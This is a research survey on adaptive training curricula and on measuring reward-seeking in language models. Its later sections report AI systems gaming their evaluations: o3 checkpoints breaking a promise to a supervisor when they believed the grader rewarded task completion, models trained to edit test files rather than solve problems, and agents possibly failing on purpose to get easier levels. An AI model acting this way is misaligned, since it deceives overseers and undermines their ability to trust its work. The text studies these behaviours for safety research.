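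*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which starts from a partially observable Markov decision process and leaves part of it open, such as the positions of the walls and the cheese. A parameter θ stands for the open part, and each value of θ gives one level. The agent receives observations from the level, but not θ itself. The teacher is a function that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over θ.

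Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, write the resulting loop as two updates:

w_{k+1} = U(w_k; D_k)

p_{k+1} = C(p_k, H_{k+1})

Here w_k is the agent's parameters after k rounds, and D_k is its experience in levels drawn from the distribution p_k. H_{k+1} is the record of its results so far. U is the learning algorithm and C is the teacher's rule. Two agents trained under the same rule C can get quite different levels because their results differ.

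### Ways of choosing levels

The simplest teacher, called domain randomisation, draws levels at random, independently of the agent. It works badly when useful levels are rare. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) paired random instructions with random grids. Most of the resulting tasks were impossible, and agents trained on these pairs learned to solve almost nothing.

Dennis and colleagues have the teacher choose levels that maximise the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Suppose the agent gets 0.2 in a maze where the best possible return is 0.9, and 0 in a maze where walls enclose the cheese. Its regret is 0.7 in the first maze and 0 in the second, so the teacher picks the first. A teacher that looked for the lowest return would pick the second, which is impossible to solve. If training reaches an equilibrium,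 where neither the teacher nor the agent can do better by changing alone, the agent's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret, a property called minimax regret.

Researchers have tried several ways of finding high-regret levels:

- A learned adversary is a teacher network that trains by reinforcement learning. In Dennis and colleagues' version, a second agent plays the same levels, and the teacher's reward is the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. Both agents get nothing in an impossible level, so the teacher gets nothing either.
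- Replay draws random levels, scores them, stores the ones with the highest scores and returns to them later. In the "robust" version, the agent learns only from the stored levels.
- Editing, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) added to replay, makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions that score well.

Learned adversaries have generally done worse than replay. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, attribute this mainly to late feedback, since the adversary lays out a whole level before it gets any reward. But replay relies on chance to produce good levels, which seldom works in large environments. Their own adversary builds each level while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view.

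The teacher can also be a language model. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) gave a language model the agent's success rates and had it write new levels for the survival game Craftax as programs. The agent's average return was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative.

### Stand-ins for regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so most teachers use a substitute. One common choice, maximum Monte Carlo, replaces the best possible return with the best the agent has achieved in that level. If the best possible return is 0.9, but the agent's best so far is 0.3 and it now expects 0.2, the score is 0.1 instead of 0.7. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent does better than its critic predicted. Mead and colleagues point out that a hard level is more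 likely to produce results worse than predicted, which this score ignores.

Mead and colleagues propose comparing the critic's estimate at the start of an attempt with its highest estimate during the attempt. If the estimate is 0.5 at the start and 0.8 halfway through, and the agent then fails, the agent could have earned at least 0.3 more than the starting estimate, assuming the critic was right and ignoring discounting. An overly optimistic critic would give impossible levels high scores, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

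*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the two older substitutes, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulation, spread evenly across success rates. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had mastered.

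Their measure of how much the agent could still learn is p(1 − p), where p is its success rate in the level. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is its room to improve. If success earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the regret in a solvable level is 1 − p, so the measure equals regret multiplied by p.

| Level | Success rate p | Regret | p(1 − p) |
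|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Medium maze | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Hard maze | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Solvable maze the agent never solves | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher with this score picks the medium maze. Rutherford and colleagues' teacher tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores, and trains it on a mixture of these and new random levels. This method outperformed replay, editing and training on random levels in all four of their test domains.

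### Regret-based teachers and goal misgeneralisation

The fourth row of the table suggests a weakness in scoring levels by p(1 − p). A mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate of zero on levels where the cheese is off its path. Training on these levels would correct the mouse, but they get the same score as impossible ones. Mitsides and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the agent ignores a level's goal and collects easy rewards instead. They added a large bonus for reaching the goal, because otherwise the teacher cannot distinguish a level that is too hard from one whose goal the agent isn't pursuing.

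True regret is highest in exactly the levels that would correct the mouse. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems based on this observation. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, has true regret greater than C there. In their setup, distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training and a larger fraction β of deployment, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

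The first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels. A policy that pursues the proxy, like the corner-seeking mouse, loses at most α on average in training. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. In deployment, the policy loses more than βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on the network's inductive biases.

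The second theorem concerns training that gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret. If an agent can see which level it is in, it could have zero regret in every level, so the trained agent's regret is at most ε in each one. The same limit applies to any mixture of levels it meets in deployment. When the agent lacks information, the limit rises by the regret it cannot avoid, which is 0.15 for the two-door mouse with its sensor.

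Real teachers only approximate this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them in three maze games, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In the first game, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent used keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

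With random levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner game, all the regret-based teachers prevented it at 1%, because they found the rare distinguishing levels and used them more often. The best teacher combined editing with exact regret, which the researchers could calculate because the games were simple. It prevented agents from learning the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

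Exact regret is rarely available, and estimates of it can be poor. In the key game, the editing teacher did worse than random levels when it estimated regret from the agent's best past return. The distinguishing levels had so few chests that the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimate of how much better it could do was too low.

A teacher also has to be able to produce distinguishing levels. The researchers had prevented edits from turning an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they lifted this restriction, editing sometimes worked even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, where designers are perhaps most likely to make mistakes.

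### The claim that agents model their teachers

In a March 2026 research statement, AI safety researcher Diksha Shrivastava claims that agents also learn about the teacher itself. Shrivastava reports that agents trained with five UED methods learned to predict the next levels, their difficulty and how much the levels would change. According to the statement, such an agent could exploit its knowledge of the teacher, and the same ability could develop into awareness of being tested.

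The evidence is not public. The statement omits accuracy figures, the names of the five methods and how Shrivastava measured the agents' predictions. There appears to be no paper or code, and Shrivastava's homepage describes the research programme but lists no results. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

Shrivastava also proposes using this knowledge for oversight. If a weak agent learns a model of the stronger system that teaches it, researchers could extract that model and check it for signs that the teacher is misaligned. This would be most useful with a teacher like Mitsides and colleagues' language model, whose choices do not follow a written formula. The proposal relies on a theorem about what robust agents must learn.

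### What the theorem requires an agent to know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables. Someone may intervene on any of these variables, and the agent knows which intervention was made. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent chooses well under a large enough set of interventions, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal structure of the environment.

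The two-door mouse shows how the proof works. Suppose the cheese is behind the left door with an unknown probability x, and the mouse has no sensor. A researcher announces that, with probability 1 − q, someone will move the cheese to the right door. The probability that the cheese is behind the left door is now qx, so an optimal mouse switches to the right door when qx falls below 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, x must be 0.8.

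The same method works for causes further back. Suppose a lamp affects where the cheese goes. The researcher forces the lamp on and then off, finds the switching point each time, and learns that the probability of "left" is 0.9 with the lamp on and 0.4 with it off. Since the probability is 0.8 when nobody touches the lamp, the lamp must normally be on 80% of the time. The proof works backwards in this way through every variable that influences the reward.

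For an optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases where a variable influences the reward without changing its expected value. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ for small δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices, but the network need not contain a separate component that stores it.

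The theorem does not directly cover agents that walk through mazes, because it excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects the reward by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

Even with that extension, the theorem's implications about a teacher depend on what the agent can see. If the mouse sees the whole maze, the shortest path to the cheese doesn't depend on who chose the maze or why, so the mouse can have zero regret without knowing anything about its teacher. Richens and Everitt's interventions include hiding some of the agent's inputs, but an agent that always sees the whole maze in training never has to cope with hidden inputs.

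Knowing how the teacher chooses levels helps an agent when part of the level is hidden. If the teacher puts the cheese behind the left door 80% of the time, a mouse without a sensor should go left. If the teacher usually puts the cheese behind the door the mouse did not choose last time, the mouse should switch doors. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes how an ideal agent would handle such uncertainty by keeping a joint belief about the current state and which version of the environment it is in. A low-regret agent may therefore have to learn how its results affect the teacher's choices.

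That is still less than learning the teacher's aims. Consider one teacher that maximises p(1 − p) because it measures expected improvement, and another that looks for levels with a success rate as close as possible to one half. Since

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

the two teachers rank all levels identically and always make the same choices. No student could tell them apart, however robust it was. The same is true of a misaligned teacher that chooses the levels a well-intentioned one would choose. At most, the theorem reaches the teacher's rule for choosing levels, and only to the extent that the rule changes the student's best action. Shrivastava's form of oversight could therefore detect a harmful aim only if it affected the levels.

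Agents could still learn more about their teachers than low regret requires. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### Reading the agent's own skill

Training a probe to predict the next level's difficulty from the agent's activations is not enough to test the claim, because the teacher bases its choices on the agent's skill and the probe could succeed using only information about that skill. The table shows how the agent's success rates at three points in training determine which level a teacher that uses p(1 − p) chooses.

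| Point in training | Easy maze | Medium maze | Hard maze | Teacher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | Easy |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Medium |
| Late | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Hard |

Many agents have a critic that estimates future reward, so their activations contain information about the agent's skill even if they contain none about the teacher. A probe trained on activations from many checkpoints could use this information to predict the next maze in every row.

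There are other shortcuts for predicting difficulty. Levels tend to get harder, so anything that reveals how long the agent has trained helps. Replay repeats old levels and editing produces near copies, so remembering the last few levels helps too. If difficulty is defined as the agent's failure rate, a probe that always output 0.5 would look accurate, because this teacher keeps the rate close to 0.5 whenever it can.

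Researchers should therefore first predict the next level from the agent's measured success rates, the training step and the most recent levels. The activations provide evidence of further knowledge only if they improve on that prediction.

### Two proposed experiments

Researchers could separate skill from knowledge of the levels by recording every level that a teacher gives one agent, then training a second agent on the same sequence. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that the same rule gives different agents different levels, so the recorded sequence would not be tailored to the second agent. Suppose the second agent learns more slowly and still has the early success rates when the recording reaches the medium maze. A probe that measures skill would predict the easy maze. If the second agent's activations predicted the medium maze better than the training step and recent levels could,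 the agent would have learned something about the sequence.

If they did not, the result would be ambiguous. The first agent's probe may have been detecting the agent's skill, but that agent may also have learned that its teacher favours half-solved levels. The second agent could not have learned this, because it was not true of its training.

Changing the teacher's scoring rule during a run would address this. With the middle success rates, p(1 − p) selects the medium maze, but regret selects the hard one. If the teacher switched from p(1 − p) to regret, the agent's skill would be the same immediately before and after the change, so a probe that reads skill would keep predicting the medium maze. An agent that tracks its teacher should make the same mistake at first, then correct it after seeing some of the new levels.

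The cleanest version would freeze the agent's parameters and let its memory carry over between levels. Training could then no longer change the agent's skill, so a new prediction would have to come from what it had observed. The new rule should also vary the kind of level, for example by alternating between easy and hard mazes, because an agent could predict repeated hard mazes just by remembering recent ones.

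If the agent's memory resets after every level, a frozen agent cannot detect a change in the teacher's rule. Researchers would have to continue training the agent and compare it with a copy whose teacher kept the old rule, at points when the two had similar success rates.

Neither experiment would show that the agent acts on its knowledge. A test of this would need levels that hide something the agent could predict from the teacher's rule, such as which door the cheese is behind. If changing the agent's representation of the rule also changed which door it chose, the agent would be using what it had learned.

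Shrivastava's larger concern is that an agent might influence its own curriculum, for example by failing on purpose to get easier levels. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same level, so it would penalise the failure without crediting it for the easier level afterwards. An agent trained to maximise its total return over many levels would have a reason to fail on purpose.

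## Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

If an agent uses what it has learned about its teacher, changing that knowledge should change its choices. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran this kind of test on language models. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and measured how far its behaviour followed the new belief.

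### Two aims that earn the same reward

Suppose a company wants its coding model to write working programs. During training, a grader runs tests on each program and rewards the ones that pass. One model might try to do what the developers want, and another might try to do what the grader rewards. As long as only working programs pass, both models write working programs and get full reward. Training adjusts a model according to its reward, so it doesn't favour the first model over the second.

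The two models behave differently only where the grader's scores don't match what the developers want. If a flaw in the tests lets a broken program pass, the first model should still fix the program, while the second may leave it broken. If there is no grader, the second model's aim doesn't determine what it will do.

More varied training can correct a corner-seeking mouse, but it may not change the second model's aim. Penalising bad behaviour may also fail, because the model may learn only that the grader penalises that behaviour in that setting.

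Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it. The grader can be the scoring process in training or in a test, or a monitor on the deployed model. An agent can earn high reward without any concept of reward, so the CoinRun agent that ran to the right does not count as a reward-seeker, and its failure was ordinary goal misgeneralisation.

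Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading. A model could learn to reward hack out of habit, for example by skipping every difficult test, without considering how its work is graded. A reward-seeker with a flawless grader couldn't reward hack, because it would have nothing to exploit.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, describes a case where the conflict is visible. A user asked one model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

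### Why the belief is trained in

A simple way to look for reward-seeking is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. Written reasoning can also mislead when a model discusses its grader and then does something unrelated.

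Researchers could instead put a statement about the grader in the prompt and see how the model reacts, but Højmark and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this. First, the beliefs they needed were false and often implausible, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops, so a model would probably disbelieve them. Second, a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. When the researchers tried this method, one model's answer looked like loyalty to users, but it had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

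They therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on documents that another language model has written as if some claim were true. The documents include news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In a screencast script, for example, programs written in a certain style pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The model learns the claim much as it learned other facts from text, and the later test prompt doesn't mention it.

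The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show a model acting on it. Otherwise, the model could imitate the behaviour they show, and a change in what it does would not be evidence of reward-seeking.

### Setting the grader against someone else

Instilling one belief in a model is not enough to show that it is trying to please its grader. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and then uses them more often. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that European law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using them.

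The solution was to give the grader and another party opposite preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

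The table shows the gap for three imaginary models.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions | Users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Uses comprehensions out of habit | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Both copies read equally often about comprehensions and loops, so a general increase in attention to either should largely cancel out. But the gap only compares the grader with users, so a model that cares equally about both would also have a gap of zero. A small gap therefore does not mean that the model ignores its grader.

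Percentage points can mislead when a behaviour is very rare or very common. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but the first makes the behaviour five times as common. The researchers therefore usually report the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate R is log(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, the first rise is 1.65 and the second is 0.16.

The researchers call this procedure contrastive synthetic document finetuning. They used three choices of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. They set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, which they expected to matter least and included as a control. About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, conveyed each party's preference, so each copy of the model trained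 on about 20 million tokens covering two parties.

In early trials, models could state the new belief when asked but often didn't use it in coding tasks. The researchers then dropped two parts of the standard recipe that stop models from bringing up the implanted facts where they don't belong. This made the beliefs more influential, although models still seldom recalled them in some tasks.

### Testing the method on models with known aims

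To check that the gap reflects whom a model serves, Højmark and colleagues built three models that each served a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. For each party, they instructed gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to act for that party and kept the runs in which it did. They rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing the party appeared to be the model's own goal, then trained a copy of the model on the rewritten runs.

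On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users.

Two of the models gave the expected results on all four kinds of coding task, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on three of them. The researchers suggest that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that the training to please users was the least successful. This is plausible, and the gap between grader and users had shifted towards users compared with the original model. Still, the case suggests that the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at showing whether it favours the grader or users.

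The validation is also easier than the real problem. The three models learned their aims from a fairly small set of examples, which probably gave them shallow habits rather than deep preferences. A method that detects such habits might not detect an aim formed over a long training run.

### Reward-seeking across the o3 checkpoints

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

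The four parties form six pairs. With three coding styles and two directions for each pair, the researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these also presented an ethical choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, because ambiguous situations might make a model think more about its grader. Here the researchers scored only the style of the code.

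Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairings of the grader with another party. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 for each pairing. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed much less, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

This comparison doesn't rule out that the late checkpoint is just better at recalling the documents. Better recall would strengthen any slight preference for the grader that the early checkpoint already had, but it wouldn't create a preference between users and the leadership if there was none. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and others, including longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

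The trend also varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems and on a task in which the model must make a promise. On a set of programming exercises and a task that mixes coding with a moral dilemma, the gap grew for some pairings but was uncertain or slightly negative for others. The researchers don't know why. These tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often.

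### Breaking a promise

Coding style is convenient to study because it is neutral, but developers care more about whether a model's honesty depends on its grader. To test this, the researchers wrote documents about agents that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences.

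They then gave the model a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by using the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so even the early gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though the documents had also taught it that the leadership wanted the task done.

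In one transcript, the model from late in training recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its promise would make the tests fail, which the grader would mark as a failure. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. In a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

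At the early checkpoint, finetuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The 40% and 24% rates therefore do not show how often the original checkpoint broke promises, and the difference between them is more informative than either rate.

At the late checkpoint, training on the documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task left promise-breaking near its original rate, while the other set of documents caused the large drop. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already had the belief that graders reward finished tasks, so these documents taught it little. Another is that the documents made honesty more salient but also made the model more inclined to do what the grader rewards, and the two effects cancelled out. Training a third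 copy on similar documents about honesty that don't mention a grader would help distinguish these explanations.

More generally, finetuning produces a new model, while the conclusions are about the original. The documents may have changed other beliefs or habits too. Comparing two matched copies removes the side effects they share, but not those that depend on which party prefers what. The researchers did not compare the original and finetuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts, which would have been a direct check for side effects.

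### Models trained to exploit their tests

If the method works, models that have learned to cheat their graders should have larger gaps. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research provided two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

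The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour on short Python problems, for the choice between comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning only to edit tests would not explain a change in how a model builds lists, so the larger gap suggests that training also produced a broader tendency to please the grader. The difference between the two models matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking. The trained models also favoured the grader more than the originals did in most of the other coding tasks. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task, where the estimates were very uncertain.

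This experiment compares models before and after a known kind of training, so it is better evidence about causes than the o3 curve. But it does not include a control copy of the model, trained for equally long on similar tasks with tests the model cannot edit. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of the increase came from learning to cheat and how much from reinforcement learning on coding tasks in general.

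### Other models and other settings

The evidence for growth over an ordinary training run comes from a single run of o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this growth with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check each answer.

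This result is hard to interpret. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, perhaps because its training differed from o3's. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. To find out, one could train a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader, as in the validation experiments, and check whether the same documents reveal the reward-seeking.

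Reward-seeking can also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the most exploitable training tasks they could find. The model cheated on many graded tasks, but on tasks without hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things when the researchers said it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

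Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. Their tasks are mostly short and simple, and a model may behave differently in long projects such as AI research. Their comparisons also don't cover everything a model might follow. For example, a model could follow the grader over users but follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour over both.

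More capable models may also recognise that someone has implanted a belief, and hide how they would otherwise act on it. The researchers searched their transcripts for signs that the models doubted the implanted beliefs and found no clear cases.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to protect some other goal, for instance because a low score would lead its developers to retrain it. Either kind of model follows the grader when one is present, so the gap is the same for both.

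If a model believes that a grader will score its answer but that nobody will use the score, its behavior should depend on why it seeks high scores. A model that values them for their own sake should still try to get one, while a model that seeks them only to avoid retraining has no reason to and may pursue its other goal instead.

The same method could test whether a model values approval itself or as a means to something else. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents in which scores affect later training and another on documents in which they don't, keeping the grader's preferences the same in both. If the gap between grader and developers disappeared in the second copy, approval was probably a means to something else. If the gap remained, the model may value approval itself, but it could also be following a habit or doubting that scores have no effect on later training.

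### How selection changes a trait

Contrastive finetuning can detect that reward-seeking has grown during training, but it doesn't explain why. Redwood Research's behavioural selection model starts from the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens patterns in a model's thinking depending on whether the behaviour they cause gets rewarded.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make part of this idea exact with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In place of a population of animals, they consider all the responses a model might give. Each response has a trait score s, such as 1 if it mentions the grader and 0 if it doesn't. A training step changes the probability of each response by a factor ω, its new probability divided by its old one. The change in the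 average trait T is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over responses from the model before the step. The first term is called selection. It is positive if the responses that become more likely tend to have more of the trait.

The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same response. Whether a text mentions the grader doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote it, so the term is zero here. It can matter for a trait measured in the network's activations, since training may change how the network represents that trait.

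For example, suppose 25% of a model's responses mention the grader. Of these, 80% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and one training step multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.1 and each wrong one by 0.9.

| Response | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions grader, correct | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |
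| Mentions grader, wrong | 5% | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| No mention, correct | 30% | 1.1 | 33% |
| No mention, wrong | 45% | 0.9 | 40.5% |

Mentions of the grader rise from 25% to 26.5%, an increase of 0.015, which equals the covariance of ω and s. The average of ω × s is 0.265 and the average of ω is 1, so the covariance is 0.265 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.015.

The calculation does not depend on why mentioning the grader correlates with correct answers. Thinking about the grader may help the model solve the problem, or the model may mention the grader mostly when it reasons at length, and the long reasoning helps. In the second case, the trait spreads without helping the model answer correctly, which Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking.

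For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the selection term can also be written as

p(1 − p) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it)

where p is the share of responses with the trait. In the example, the averages are 1.06 and 0.98, and 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.08 is again 0.015. If only 1% of responses mentioned the grader, the same advantage would add just 0.08 percentage points in one step. A rare trait can therefore spread slowly for a long time before it becomes noticeable.

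### Testing the Price equation on language models

Soubki and colleagues first used a simple simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on an action's quality but not on the trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when it was negatively correlated. The Price equation reproduced these changes. It must do so when every quantity is known, because it follows from the definitions.

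In a real language model, researchers can only estimate these quantities from samples. To test whether such estimates are accurate enough to be useful, Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The suggestion's accuracy varied from 10% to 90% across training runs. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion.

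The test of how easily suggestions swayed the model used 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. It compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer and when the prompt suggested the other. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. The Price estimates closely tracked the change over 100 training steps.

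In this experiment, following suggestions directly earned reward whenever the suggestion was right, so the simulated policy is the clearer case of hitchhiking.

The equation also needs the model's probabilities after each step, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. Predicting how a trait will change requires something more, such as the fitted feature values that Brown and Young used for their maze agents. *Value Dynamics* describes another attempt at prediction, in which a judge selects among a model's candidate answers over many rounds. Two measurements from the first round predict where one of the model's values ends up: how much the candidate answers vary, and how strongly the judge's preferences correlate with that value.

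### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out to identify which pressures in training make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as measurable quantities, so researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. They verified it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

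Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, the model has 1,000 episodes to practice a trick that works in only one of them, but with 5,000 environments it has only two episodes. In either case, it could use all 10,000 episodes to practice the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

*Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very unlikely at the start, enough variety lets it dominate by the end of training. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. If the slope of that line were −1, reward-seeking that was ten times rarer at the start would need ten times as much variety to dominate.

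Like reward-seeking, arithmetic is useful in many environments, and so is trying to do what the developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, training in varied environments should help a model that tries to do what they want as much as one that seeks reward. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only if it is easier to learn or if some graders reward things the developers don't want.

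The o3 results fit this account but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether reward-seeking responses earned more reward during the run. Researchers with access to such a run could check, at each checkpoint, whether responses that reason about the grader score higher than other responses to the same prompts. They could then repeat the comparison after removing the tasks with flawed tests. If the advantage disappeared, fixing the graders would be a promising way to slow the growth of reward-seeking.
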